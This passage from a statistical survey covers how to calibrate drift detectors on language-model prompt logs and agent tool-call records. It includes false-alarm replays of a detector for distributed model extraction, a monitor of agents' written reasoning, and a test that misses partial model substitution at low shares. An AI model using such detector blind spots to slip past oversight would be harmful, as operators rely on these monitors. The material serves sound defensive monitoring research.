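Finding the cause of a change takes further comparisons. An operator who can identify accounts could test returning users and newcomers separately. On Copilot, most of the change would appear among newcomers. This isn't possible with WildChat, because it identifies people only by a hashed IP address, and Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of its users have just one conversation. Searching for prompts that begin the same way, as Hicke and Tomlinson did, requires no accounts and can reveal a script that isn't visible from topic labels.

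## False alarms when tests are replayed on past traffic

To replay a test on past traffic, an operator picks a period with no known relevant change and sets the threshold using only the earlier weeks. The operator then runs the test on each later week, without adding any artificial change, and counts the alarms.

Ordinary traffic drifts, so the later weeks really do differ from the earlier ones, unlike random draws from one shuffled collection. An alarm may therefore be statistically correct and still count as false, because the operator was looking for a different kind of change.

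### A replay on WildChat

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) replayed several tests for detecting model extraction spread over many accounts. It used about one million WildChat messages from April 2023 to April 2024 and treated each hashed IP address as an account. The last 24 of the 56 weeks were test weeks, and the nominal level was 1%.

When Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks of traffic, the tests raised alarms on 12% of later weeks that had no planted changes. Some later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any of the early weeks, and the traffic as a whole had moved far from the fixed reference.

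Rolling calibration updates the threshold every week. Khilar compared each of the eight preceding weeks with the four weeks before it, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the results. To cause an alarm, the current week must differ from its recent past by more than earlier weeks usually differed from theirs. This allows for slow drift, but most of the tests still fired too often:

| Test, with rolling calibration | False alarms at a nominal 1% |
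|---|---|
| Purpose-built group statistic | 0.7% |
| Whole-window shift test | 4.1% |
| MMD | 11.6% |
| Busiest accounts' share of traffic | 14.2% |

The whole-window shift test measures how concentrated a week's prompts are compared with recent traffic. The purpose-built statistic finds a group of accounts whose prompts deviate from recent traffic in the same way, then compares how tightly that group clusters at the scale of broad topics and at the scale of near-copies. Khilar attributes the purpose-built statistic's low false-alarm rate to this comparison between scales. A general drift in traffic, or a change in the number of accounts, affects both scales, so its effect largely cancels out.

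In an earlier set of runs, Khilar used a nominal level of 5%, eight test weeks and windows of two sizes:

| How Khilar set the threshold | 100 accounts | 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on early weeks | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| On the four preceding weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| On the four preceding weeks, each compared with its own recent past | 3.4% | 28.7% |

Larger windows probably raised the false-alarm rate because random variation shrinks as a window grows, while the drift between weeks does not. An operator who enlarges the window to gain power will also detect more ordinary drift.

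Khilar had made many design choices after seeing results on the same 24 weeks, which could make the final tests look better than they were. To check, Khilar froze three versions of the group-based detector and ran them once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, with thresholds set from all earlier weeks instead of the last eight. The detectors fired on 1.8% to 1.9% of windows, and the alarms fell in two or three of the 17 weeks. With a second embedding model, they fired on 0% to 1.3% of windows. Khilar advises operators to expect about twice the nominal false-alarm rate.

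A false alarm rate of 1.8% gives a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in 16 independent weekly checks. About a quarter of Khilar's replays without a planted change raised at least one. The 17 weeks ended just before the large bursts of templated prompts that Hicke and Tomlinson found in WildChat, so the replay doesn't show how the detectors would have handled those. Khilar reports no MMD result for these weeks.

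The alarms indicated shifts in topic, which were not necessarily misuse. Khilar also planted harmless evaluation runs, in which a few accounts submitted a standard set of maths questions. The purpose-built statistic raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of the weeks with these runs, about as often as it did for planted extraction. An operator would have to look at the flagged accounts to tell a customer testing the model from somebody copying it.

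### The same test under random splits

Khilar's MMD baseline follows the test that Liu and colleagues designed, which had a false-alarm rate of 0.3% in their experiments. Khilar's rate was 11.6%, even though Khilar used a stricter nominal level of 1%, compared with 5% for Liu and colleagues.

Averaging over 20 reference windows made their main version stricter than intended, so the fairer comparison is with their version that used one reference window per check, which fired on 5.3% of unchanged windows. The MMD test was therefore well calibrated when both windows came from one shuffled collection, but fired almost 12 times too often when they came from different weeks. The two studies also used different texts and window sizes, so the order of the weeks may not explain the whole difference.

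The MMD statistic was still informative. When Khilar planted a coordinated set of maths prompts, a changed window had a higher MMD than an unchanged one 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the purpose-built statistic. The problem was the threshold, which was set on earlier weeks and did not suit later ones. Separately, detection falls when the reference already contains the change being sought.

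### Ten prompts from each user

A permutation test that shuffles individual prompts counts each one as separate evidence. But users repeat themselves, so ten prompts from one person provide less information about the traffic than ten prompts from ten people.

Suppose an operator compares the average length of prompts in two windows. Each window has 1,000 prompts, ten from each of 100 users, and nobody appears in both. The lengths of two prompts from the same user have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then

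1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

times as large as it would be for independent prompts. Shuffling individual prompts breaks up this dependence, so the shuffled differences vary too little. The test fires when the real difference exceeds 1.645 of the standard deviations that the shuffles suggest. The true standard deviation is √2.8, or 1.67, times as large, so this cut-off is only 0.98 true standard deviations above zero. A one-sided test with a nominal level of 5% therefore fires about 16% of the time.

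Adding more users does not lower the false alarm rate, which is still 16% with 10,000 users in each window and ten prompts per user. Extending the window to cover more days can raise the rate, because the same users return and the number of prompts per user rises.

Uneven use also raises the false alarm rate. If one user in each window sends 109 prompts and the other 99 users send nine each, the average is still ten, but the variance is 4.8 times as large as for independent prompts, and the test fires about 23% of the time. Users who send equal numbers of prompts in both windows lower the rate, because their habits cancel out. This helps little with WildChat, where most users appear only once.

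Simulations and real logs show errors of this size. In the 2020 paper *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan*, tests of means that ignored clusters in the data rejected a true null hypothesis in up to 14.2% of simulations at a nominal 5% level. Permutation tests that accounted for the clusters brought the rate much closer to 5%.

In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) used Facebook logs to compare how often randomly assigned groups of users clicked on search results. Because the groups were random, any significant difference was a false alarm. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recomputes a result many times after randomly reweighting the data. With two weeks of data and a separate weight for each observation, they found a significant difference nearly 50% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. Giving all of a user's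 observations the same weight lowered the rate to about 5%.

The average observation in their search data came from the same user as about 34 others. With a correlation of 0.2, the formula above gives a false-alarm rate of 49% for a two-sided test, so 0.2 is a plausible value for that data. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent correlation for prompts, which would depend on the feature or embedding the operator uses.

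### Keeping users, blocks and weeks together

The natural remedy is to shuffle users instead of prompts, so that all of a user's prompts move to the same window. Zhang, Merikangas and colleagues (2021) do this for tests on minimum spanning trees in *Two-sample tests for repeated measurements of histogram objects*. They use physical activity data that wearable devices recorded over several days. They build a graph from nine trees, with one point for each day of each person's data, then shuffle whole people between the two groups.

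They also count links between two days from the same person separately from links between different people. If nothing has changed, a group with half the people should have about half the same-person links. A large departure from half means people in one group vary more from day to day. With prompts, the same count could show that users had become more repetitive, even if the overall mix of topics stayed the same.

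The method requires the same number of observations from every person. An operator could draw ten prompts from each user, but this would exclude everyone who sent fewer. *Change-Point Detection With Multivariate Repeated Measures* (Han, Zhang and Song, 2025) extends the method to finding when a change occurred, but still requires an equal number of observations per person.

Kernel tests such as the MMD have a similar remedy. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, show that ordinary permutation causes too many false alarms when observations depend on their neighbours in time. Their method multiplies each observation's contribution by a random number, using similar numbers for neighbouring observations. This preserves their dependence when estimating how much the MMD varies by chance. *Continuous-time learning of probability distributions*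 (2026), a study of young children with diabetes, adapts the method to repeated measurements by using one multiplier for each participant.

When prompts close together in the log depend on each other, an operator can shuffle blocks of consecutive prompts instead of individual prompts. Chen (2019), in *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency*, tested this with the edge-count scan on a minimum spanning tree. The procedure joins the end of the log to its beginning, cuts the resulting circle into blocks from a random starting point, and shuffles the blocks. In simulations with a correlation of only 0.1 between successive observations, ordinary shuffling gave too many false alarms, and blocks of five restored the correct rate. Using blocks reduced power only slightly on independent data, where the scan detected a shift in 77.9% of runs with blocks and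 79.1% without.

Shuffling users still assumes that users act independently. Khilar gives the example of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems in the same week. Shuffling those students across both windows makes the windows more alike than two real weeks would be, so the threshold comes out too low. The same happens when a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts.

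Khilar measured this in a simulation where users sent images to a classifier. Some groups of ten accounts focused on the same narrow subject, and a fifth of all accounts followed a weekly trend. When the threshold was set by resampling individual accounts, one test had a false-alarm rate of 31% and another raised a false alarm every time. Resampling whole past windows, which kept the groups and trends intact, reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.6%. The rolling thresholds in the WildChat replay also come from whole past weeks.

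### Why 960 windows are not 960 trials

Keeping weeks together leaves the operator with few independent observations. Khilar drew 40 windows from each of the 24 test weeks, and one version of the detector raised no false alarms on any of the 960. If the windows were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below about 0.3%. But windows from the same week share its news, deadlines and heavy users. With the week as the unit, there are only 24 trials, and the 95% upper bound rises to about 12%.

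The other rates are uncertain for the same reason. The whole-window shift test's 4.1% is equivalent to one week in which every window raised a false alarm, and the MMD's 11.6% to just under three such weeks. If the MMD alarms did come from three weeks out of 24, the true rate could be from about 3% to 32%. The replay is good evidence that a threshold can fail on later weeks, but it estimates each test's false alarm rate only roughly.

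Having few weeks also makes the threshold unreliable. Suppose all windows in a week have nearly the same score, and the order of the weeks carries no information. The current week then has a 1/9 chance, or 11%, of being the highest of the nine. A test with its threshold near the maximum of the eight preceding weeks will raise an alarm about that often, which is close to the MMD's 11.6%. Some of the excess alarms may therefore come from using only eight weeks to set the threshold rather than from lasting drift.

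Drawing more windows from those eight weeks would not help. If scores depended entirely on the week, testing at the 1% level would require at least 99 past weeks. Few operators have logs that long, and the oldest weeks, from almost two years ago, might no longer resemble current traffic.

### When the sample sizes don't match

A threshold can also fail when calibration and the live test use different sample sizes. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans its own steps and uses tools. The monitor embeds the agent's written reasoning, then compares the average embedding of 500 approved examples with that of the latest 100 using cosine distance, which is based on the angle between them.

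A common way to set a threshold is to repeatedly split the 500 approved examples into two halves and record the distance between the halves' averages each time. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, a threshold set this way for a nominal 5% false-alarm rate flagged about 90% of agents whose behaviour had not changed.

The error comes from the smaller live window. An average of 100 examples varies more than an average of 250. The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to the sum of 1 divided by each sample size:

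| Comparison | Variance, relative to one example |
|---|---|
| Two halves of 250 | 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 |
| 500 approved and 100 live | 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 |

In one dimension, a live variance 50% larger than the calibration variance would raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 11%, but the simulated embeddings had 128 coordinates. The squared distance adds up random variation from all of them, so when the inputs have not changed, it stays within a narrow range around its mean. Raising that mean by 50% puts most live comparisons above the old threshold. If the coordinates vary independently and equally, the expected false-alarm rate is about 93%, close to the simulated result.

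The remedy is to calibrate with the live sample sizes. Narayanan and Nagaraj draw 500 examples with replacement for the reference and 100 for the window, compute the distance, and repeat this 1,000 times. With the new threshold, none of the ten unchanged agents in the simulation triggered an alarm, but ten agents are too few to confirm a 5% false alarm rate, and the embeddings were synthetic. They also warn that the method assumes independent examples, so the threshold may be too low for live traffic that drifts or repeats itself.

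### Spanning trees and classifiers

Khilar's replay did not include a Friedman-Rafsky test or a classifier trained to tell two windows apart, and no published replay on prompts appears to have tested either. The reasoning about dependence still applies to both methods and suggests that repeated prompts could affect them much more than they affect a comparison of averages.

Suppose that in each window of 1,000 prompts, 50 users send one request twice with slightly different wording, and every other prompt comes from a different user. If the two versions of each request are closer to each other than to any other prompt, the tree must link them, so it contains 100 edges that cannot join the two windows. The expected number of between-sample edges then falls from 1,000 to 950, but the threshold from shuffling individual prompts is still about 963.

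For the classifier test, suppose the operator splits the prompts at random into training and test halves, and the classifier gives each test prompt the label of its nearest training prompt. About 50 test prompts will have their other version in the training half, and the classifier will label all of these correctly. Its expected accuracy rises to 52.5%, just below the 52.6% needed for an alarm. The false-alarm rates at a nominal 5% are then approximately:

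| Test | False alarms when 5% of prompts are repeats |
|---|---|
| Comparison of average length | 6% |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, random split | 47% |
| Friedman-Rafsky, shuffling prompts | 73% |

This example shows that the Friedman-Rafsky test can be extremely sensitive to repetition, although it was insensitive to gradual changes in the share of familiar topics. Removing exact duplicates would not prevent these alarms, because the repeated requests differ slightly.

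Shuffling whole users corrects the Friedman-Rafsky threshold in this example. The classifier test also needs all of a user's prompts to be in the same half, so that the classifier cannot recognise users from training. Its threshold needs to come from shuffling whole users in the test half, because a classifier that is wrong about one of a user's prompts will often be wrong about the others. If those errors have a correlation of 0.2 and each user has ten test prompts, the usual binomial threshold still gives false alarms about 16% of the time.

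Mismatched sample sizes are less of a problem for permutation tests, because shuffling the labels keeps both windows at their original sizes. They become a problem if the operator sets the threshold using past weeks. The expected number of between-sample edges is 2mn/N, so a busy week and a quiet week have different expected counts even when their prompts come from the same source. Standardising the count corrects for this, but the test still has more power to detect ordinary drift in a busy week.

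Rolling calibration on whole weeks can work with either test, since it needs only one score for each comparison. Nobody has measured how well the resulting thresholds work on later weeks of prompts. A classifier might learn each week's news and deadlines and raise false alarms as often as the MMD did, or past weeks might have varied so much in these respects that the threshold already accounts for the differences.

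## Evidence from records of tool use

An operator can monitor records of a model's tool calls, such as web searches or file edits, as well as its prompts. A typical record contains the tool's name, the arguments, the call's position in the session and the result.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 635,886 sessions in which AI agents worked on public software projects on GitHub. The sessions contain 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 per session with a log. File operations account for 39.9% of the calls and shell commands for 37.4%.

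Tool logs need some cleaning before a test. When a user resumes a conversation, the software copies the earlier calls into the new transcript, so *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) counts each call once. In 723 agent runs that *IdeaTrail* (2026) examined, several calls shared an ID, which can attach a result to the wrong call.

### Separating users, model and tools

A change in these records can come from what users ask, what the model chooses to do or how the tools behave. Let x be the user's request, a₁, a₂, … the calls and r₁, r₂, … their results. The probability of a session is then

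P(x) × π(a₁ | x) × τ(r₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | x, a₁, r₁) × τ(r₂ | a₂) × …,

where P describes users' requests, π the model's choices and τ the tools' responses. For tools that keep a memory, τ also depends on earlier calls. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) adds that system prompts, policy documents and permissions can change an agent's runs too. In this formula they are part of π.

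A change in the tools can also alter the model's choices. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave models several tools for the same job and, during a session, changed which tools were reliable without telling the models. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. An operator who counted only tool names might blame the model for a fault in a tool.

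To separate the causes, an operator can hold some parts of the session fixed:

| Comparison between two dates | Held fixed | Change it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Users' opening messages | Nothing, as neither model nor tools have acted yet | Users' requests |
| The model's first call | Prompts and tool descriptions | The model's choices |
| Results of recorded calls | Tool names and arguments | The tools' behaviour |

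The second comparison uses the first call because later calls depend on the tools' results. To compare later calls, the operator can give the model the recorded results instead of running the tools again.

If the operator cannot replay prompts, they can group logged sessions by similar opening prompts and shuffle the window labels only within each group. A rise in debugging requests then causes no alarm if the model handles each request as before. This works only if the prompts within a group are alike in every way that affects the model's choices.

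Replays also need a baseline, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which repeated runs of the same model version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A model's behaviour can also change while its version name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) ran a permutation test on the probabilities that models assigned to the first token of their replies, and found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of live services. The prompts were fixed, so the test could detect changes only in the models, not in their inputs.

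### Two weeks of sessions

Suppose an agent has four tools, and the operator records how often each session uses them. Two weeks of 100 sessions contain only five kinds of session:

| Search, read, edit, run | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 38 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 25 | 27 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 17 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 15 |

A chi-squared test compares the counts in each category with those expected if both weeks had the same distribution. Applied to the total calls to each tool, the test gives a p-value of 0.56, because only the "run" total changes much, from 23 to 35. That p-value is also unreliable, since calls in the same session are not independent. Applied to the counts of the five kinds of session, the test gives a statistic of 14.7 and a p-value of 0.005.

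A decision tree on the counts would first split off the sessions that run code more than once, of which there are 3 in week 1 and 15 in week 2. Its second split would separate the sessions that run code once, 17 in week 1 and 5 in week 2, from those that never run it. If the operator uses the drop in the Gini index at the first split as the test statistic, shuffling the labels gives a p-value of about 0.01. The tree also makes the change easy to describe, because 20 sessions run code in each week but more of them do so twice in week 2.

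Neither test shows why the pattern of tool use changed. Users may have asked for more checking, a new model version may check its work more often, or the tool may have started failing on the first attempt. The operator could look at the results of the first run in each session, then replay the same calls and prompts.

To build a spanning tree, one can measure the distance between two sessions by summing the absolute differences in their four counts. Each kind of session in the table is then at distance 1 from the next, and identical sessions are at distance 0.

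### Many trees of the same length

Identical sessions allow many minimum spanning trees, as duplicate prompts do. In this example, more than 10³³⁰ trees have the same minimum length. They all link the five kinds of session in a chain, but they link the identical sessions within each kind differently. The number of between-sample edges can range from 5 to 199 depending on which tree the software builds, compared with an expected 100.

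Shuffling the sessions before building the tree prevents bias from their order in the log, but the result still depends on chance. A randomly chosen tree has about 95 between-sample edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The test signals a change at 88 or fewer such edges, so it would detect this change with probability of only about 0.18.

Zhang and Chen (2017), in *Graph-based two-sample tests for data with repeated observations*, found the same problem in the phone records that Chen and Friedman had used to compare weekdays with weekends. They built four graphs, each from nine trees and all equally good by the minimum-length rule, and the p-values from one test ranged from 0.004 to 0.871 across the four.

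Chen and Zhang (2012), in *Graph-Based Tests for Two-Sample Comparisons of Categorical Data*, solved this by averaging the edge count over all minimum spanning trees. Let n₁ₖ and n₂ₖ be the numbers of sessions of kind k in the two weeks, and mₖ their sum. If only one minimum tree connects the kinds themselves, the average is

R = Σₖ 2n₁ₖn₂ₖ / mₖ + Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ (n₁ᵤn₂ᵥ + n₁ᵥn₂ᵤ) / (mᵤmᵥ),

where the second sum covers the links between kinds. In the example, the first sum is 92.7 and the second is 2.2, which gives R = 94.8 after rounding. This is still only about 5 below the expected 100, but the standard deviation under shuffling falls from 7 to 1.4, because averaging removes the luck of which tree the software builds. The p-value is about 0.006.

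This is close to the chi-squared result because, when the windows are equal in size, the first sum equals (N − χ²)/2, where N is the total number of sessions and χ² is the chi-squared statistic on the kinds of session. The similarity between kinds affects only the second sum, which has four terms here. If there are only a few kinds and each is common, the averaged tree test is almost the same as a chi-squared test.

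Similarity between records matters more when there are many rare kinds. Chen and Zhang analysed 64 patients in two groups, described by the presence or absence of 17 clinical features. Only two patients had the same features, so there were 63 kinds. The chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.52, while three graph tests gave about 0.001. Tool records probably fall between this extreme and data with only a few common kinds. Agents often rely on a few tools. In *GenericAgent* (2026), one tool accounted for 50.4% of the Claude Code calls. Short sessions will therefore often match exactly, while sessions with dozens of calls rarely will.

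Chen and Zhang's other remedy keeps every edge that appears in at least one minimum tree, which gives more weight to edges between kinds. In the example, this graph has 5,960 edges between the two samples, compared with an expected 5,940, so a test for too few such edges would miss the change. The count is high because sessions moved from one kind to its nearest neighbour, and the graph connects the week 1 sessions that run code once to the week 2 sessions that run it twice. Neither remedy was always better in Chen and Zhang's simulations.

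If the tree between kinds is not unique either, averaging over every tree can become impossible. One of their examples, with 64 kinds, has 1.66 × 10⁴⁵ such trees. So they combine the minimum trees between kinds into one graph and average only over the ways of attaching individual observations to it. Zhang and Chen extended these methods to the generalised edge-count test S, and *Asymptotic distribution-free change-point detection for data with repeated observations* (2020) extended them to scans for the time of a change.

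An operator whose sessions fall into only a few kinds should compute the p-value by shuffling the sample labels. The normal approximation requires many kinds of session, and in the example it gives a p-value of about 0.0001, which is roughly 50 times too small.

### Order and dependence

Counts of tool calls don't record their order. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers two million tool calls from coding agents. The agents often started by reading and searching, and ended by editing files and running commands that save or publish code. The call for leaving planning mode made up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a reply.

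Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. "Search, read, edit, run" and "search, read, run, edit" have the same tool counts, but their edit distance is 2. The distance needs adjusting for session length, because two 45-call sessions that differ in nine calls are at distance 9, while two three-call sessions with nothing in common are at distance 3. Dividing by the longer session's length gives 0.2 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

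The operator also has to decide whether two calls to the same tool with different arguments match. The distance may not have to be exactly right. Chen and Zhang simulated people's rankings of four objects, and the graph tests had much more power than chi-squared tests even with a different distance from the one that generated the data. Edit distances are whole numbers, so ties remain common and the averaging method is still useful.

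Calls within a session depend on one another, because they serve the same request and the model often issues them in batches. Shuffling individual calls therefore causes extra false alarms, just as shuffling individual prompts does when users repeat themselves. With 45.6 calls per session and a correlation of only 0.05 between them, a one-sided test at a nominal 5% level would raise a false alarm about 18% of the time. Shuffling whole sessions avoids this, but sessions may also depend on one another. The sessions in AgentLogs belong to 363,624 tasks, and a developer's follow-up request starts a new session on the same task, so shuffling whole tasks or users is safer.

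### Replaying prompts to test the model

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test whether a commercial service runs the model it advertises. They observe which tools the model chooses, not users' inputs or the tools' behaviour. Each of their 20 fixed prompts offers several tools that could do the same job, such as three calendar programs. They send each prompt 50 times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model.

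Their test is an MMD in which two choices have similarity 1 if both the prompt and the chosen tool are the same, and 0 otherwise. The MMD² then reduces to

T = Σ (f₁ − f₂)²,

where f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies of a given prompt and tool choice in the two samples, and the sum covers all combinations. Shuffling the labels within each prompt sets the threshold. Unlike a chi-squared test, T does not divide by the expected counts, so common choices have more influence. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends the same squared difference for sparse drift in discrete data. It also warns that no monitoring window can compensate for a reference that is too short.

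Wang and colleagues' test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 different models and raised no false alarms when they compared each model with itself. With five samples per prompt instead of 50, it distinguished 66% of the pairs. When they added system prompts to five unchanged models, the test raised a false alarm in 1 of 15 trials, compared with 10 of 15 for an MMD test on the models' text. Fifteen trials are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

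The test was much weaker when only some requests went to a different model. In one pairing, it detected the substitute when it answered 60% of requests but not when it answered 50%. In another, it detected the substitute at 70% but not at 60%. Mixing scales each difference in frequency by the substitute's share of requests, so T scales with the square of that share.

*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) also uses fixed queries, but compares embeddings of the agents' answers instead of tool choices. Its test places all the agents in a common low-dimensional space, measures how far one agent moved between two dates, and shuffles that agent's answers between the dates to set the threshold. The original version had a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10%. Building the space from half of the answers and testing on the other half brought the rate close to 5%.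 The test measures the combined effect of the model, its tools and its data, so it cannot show which of them changed.

In simulations with 20 queries, the power of this second version was:

| Queries affected | Same shift in each affected query | Same total shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.79 | 0.78 |

When one query in 20 changed by the ordinary amount, the test did little better than chance. It detected the change reliably only when that query changed by about 4.5 times the ordinary amount. The test could therefore miss a new model version that handles one tool differently if few of the fixed queries use that tool.

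Bridgeford and Helm also tested 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. The underlying model stayed fixed while each agent's database of its politician's tweets grew, so any change in the answers had to come from the retrieved tweets. Answers about public health changed most around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, while answers about sweets showed no such pattern.

### Tools that change under a fixed version

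*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested tools directly by repeating recorded calls with identical arguments. The tools came from 16 published servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Over eleven weeks, the responses of 7 of the 59 tools changed beyond their initial variation, although the recorded server versions stayed the same.

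Three of the tools that changed were weather tools, whose answers should change. Responses from a tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation changed gradually. On a scale from 0 for identical responses to 1, their distance from the original was 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days. The wording of the other three tools' error messages changed after a reinstallation, probably because the reinstallation brought in a different version of a supporting library. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of these changes.

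After 24 hours, 12 tools had given at least one different response, but only four had changed by more than their baseline variation. Chen and colleagues also excluded three apparent changes that came from their test software or computer. Tools that keep state between calls need to be reset before each replay, because otherwise a counter that correctly returns 8 after 7 would appear to have changed.

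Public registries would not have shown these changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that the MCP registry does not keep versions of tool definitions. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) notes that a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same.

Logged results can reveal such changes without replays. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a live system in which a data source silently switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. An agent that reviewed the logs in batches noticed the change. A test on the number of calls to each tool could easily have missed it.

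### Logs from live deployments

No published study appears to have tried the Friedman-Rafsky test, another edge-count test or a classifier two-sample test on tool-call logs from a live deployment. Such logs have only recently become available, and many are incomplete. According to Richards and colleagues, Microsoft published only aggregate figures from its study of 13.5 million conversations, and a dataset from 43 developers leaves out prompts and tool inputs.

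AgentLogs includes prompts, arguments and results, and one episode in it suggests that changes in logging can also shift the data. From 24 November to 8 December 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were requests for code review, which are rare in the rest of the log. GitHub still offers code review, so Richards and colleagues suspect that it only briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions. A two-sample test would almost certainly have detected a change, even if users, models and tools had all stayed the same.

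Separating the causes would also be difficult with AgentLogs, because the model's identity is missing from 25.3% of sessions and the custom instructions that developers gave the agent are often missing too. An operator who saves the model version, instructions and tool versions with every session can make comparisons that AgentLogs does not allow.
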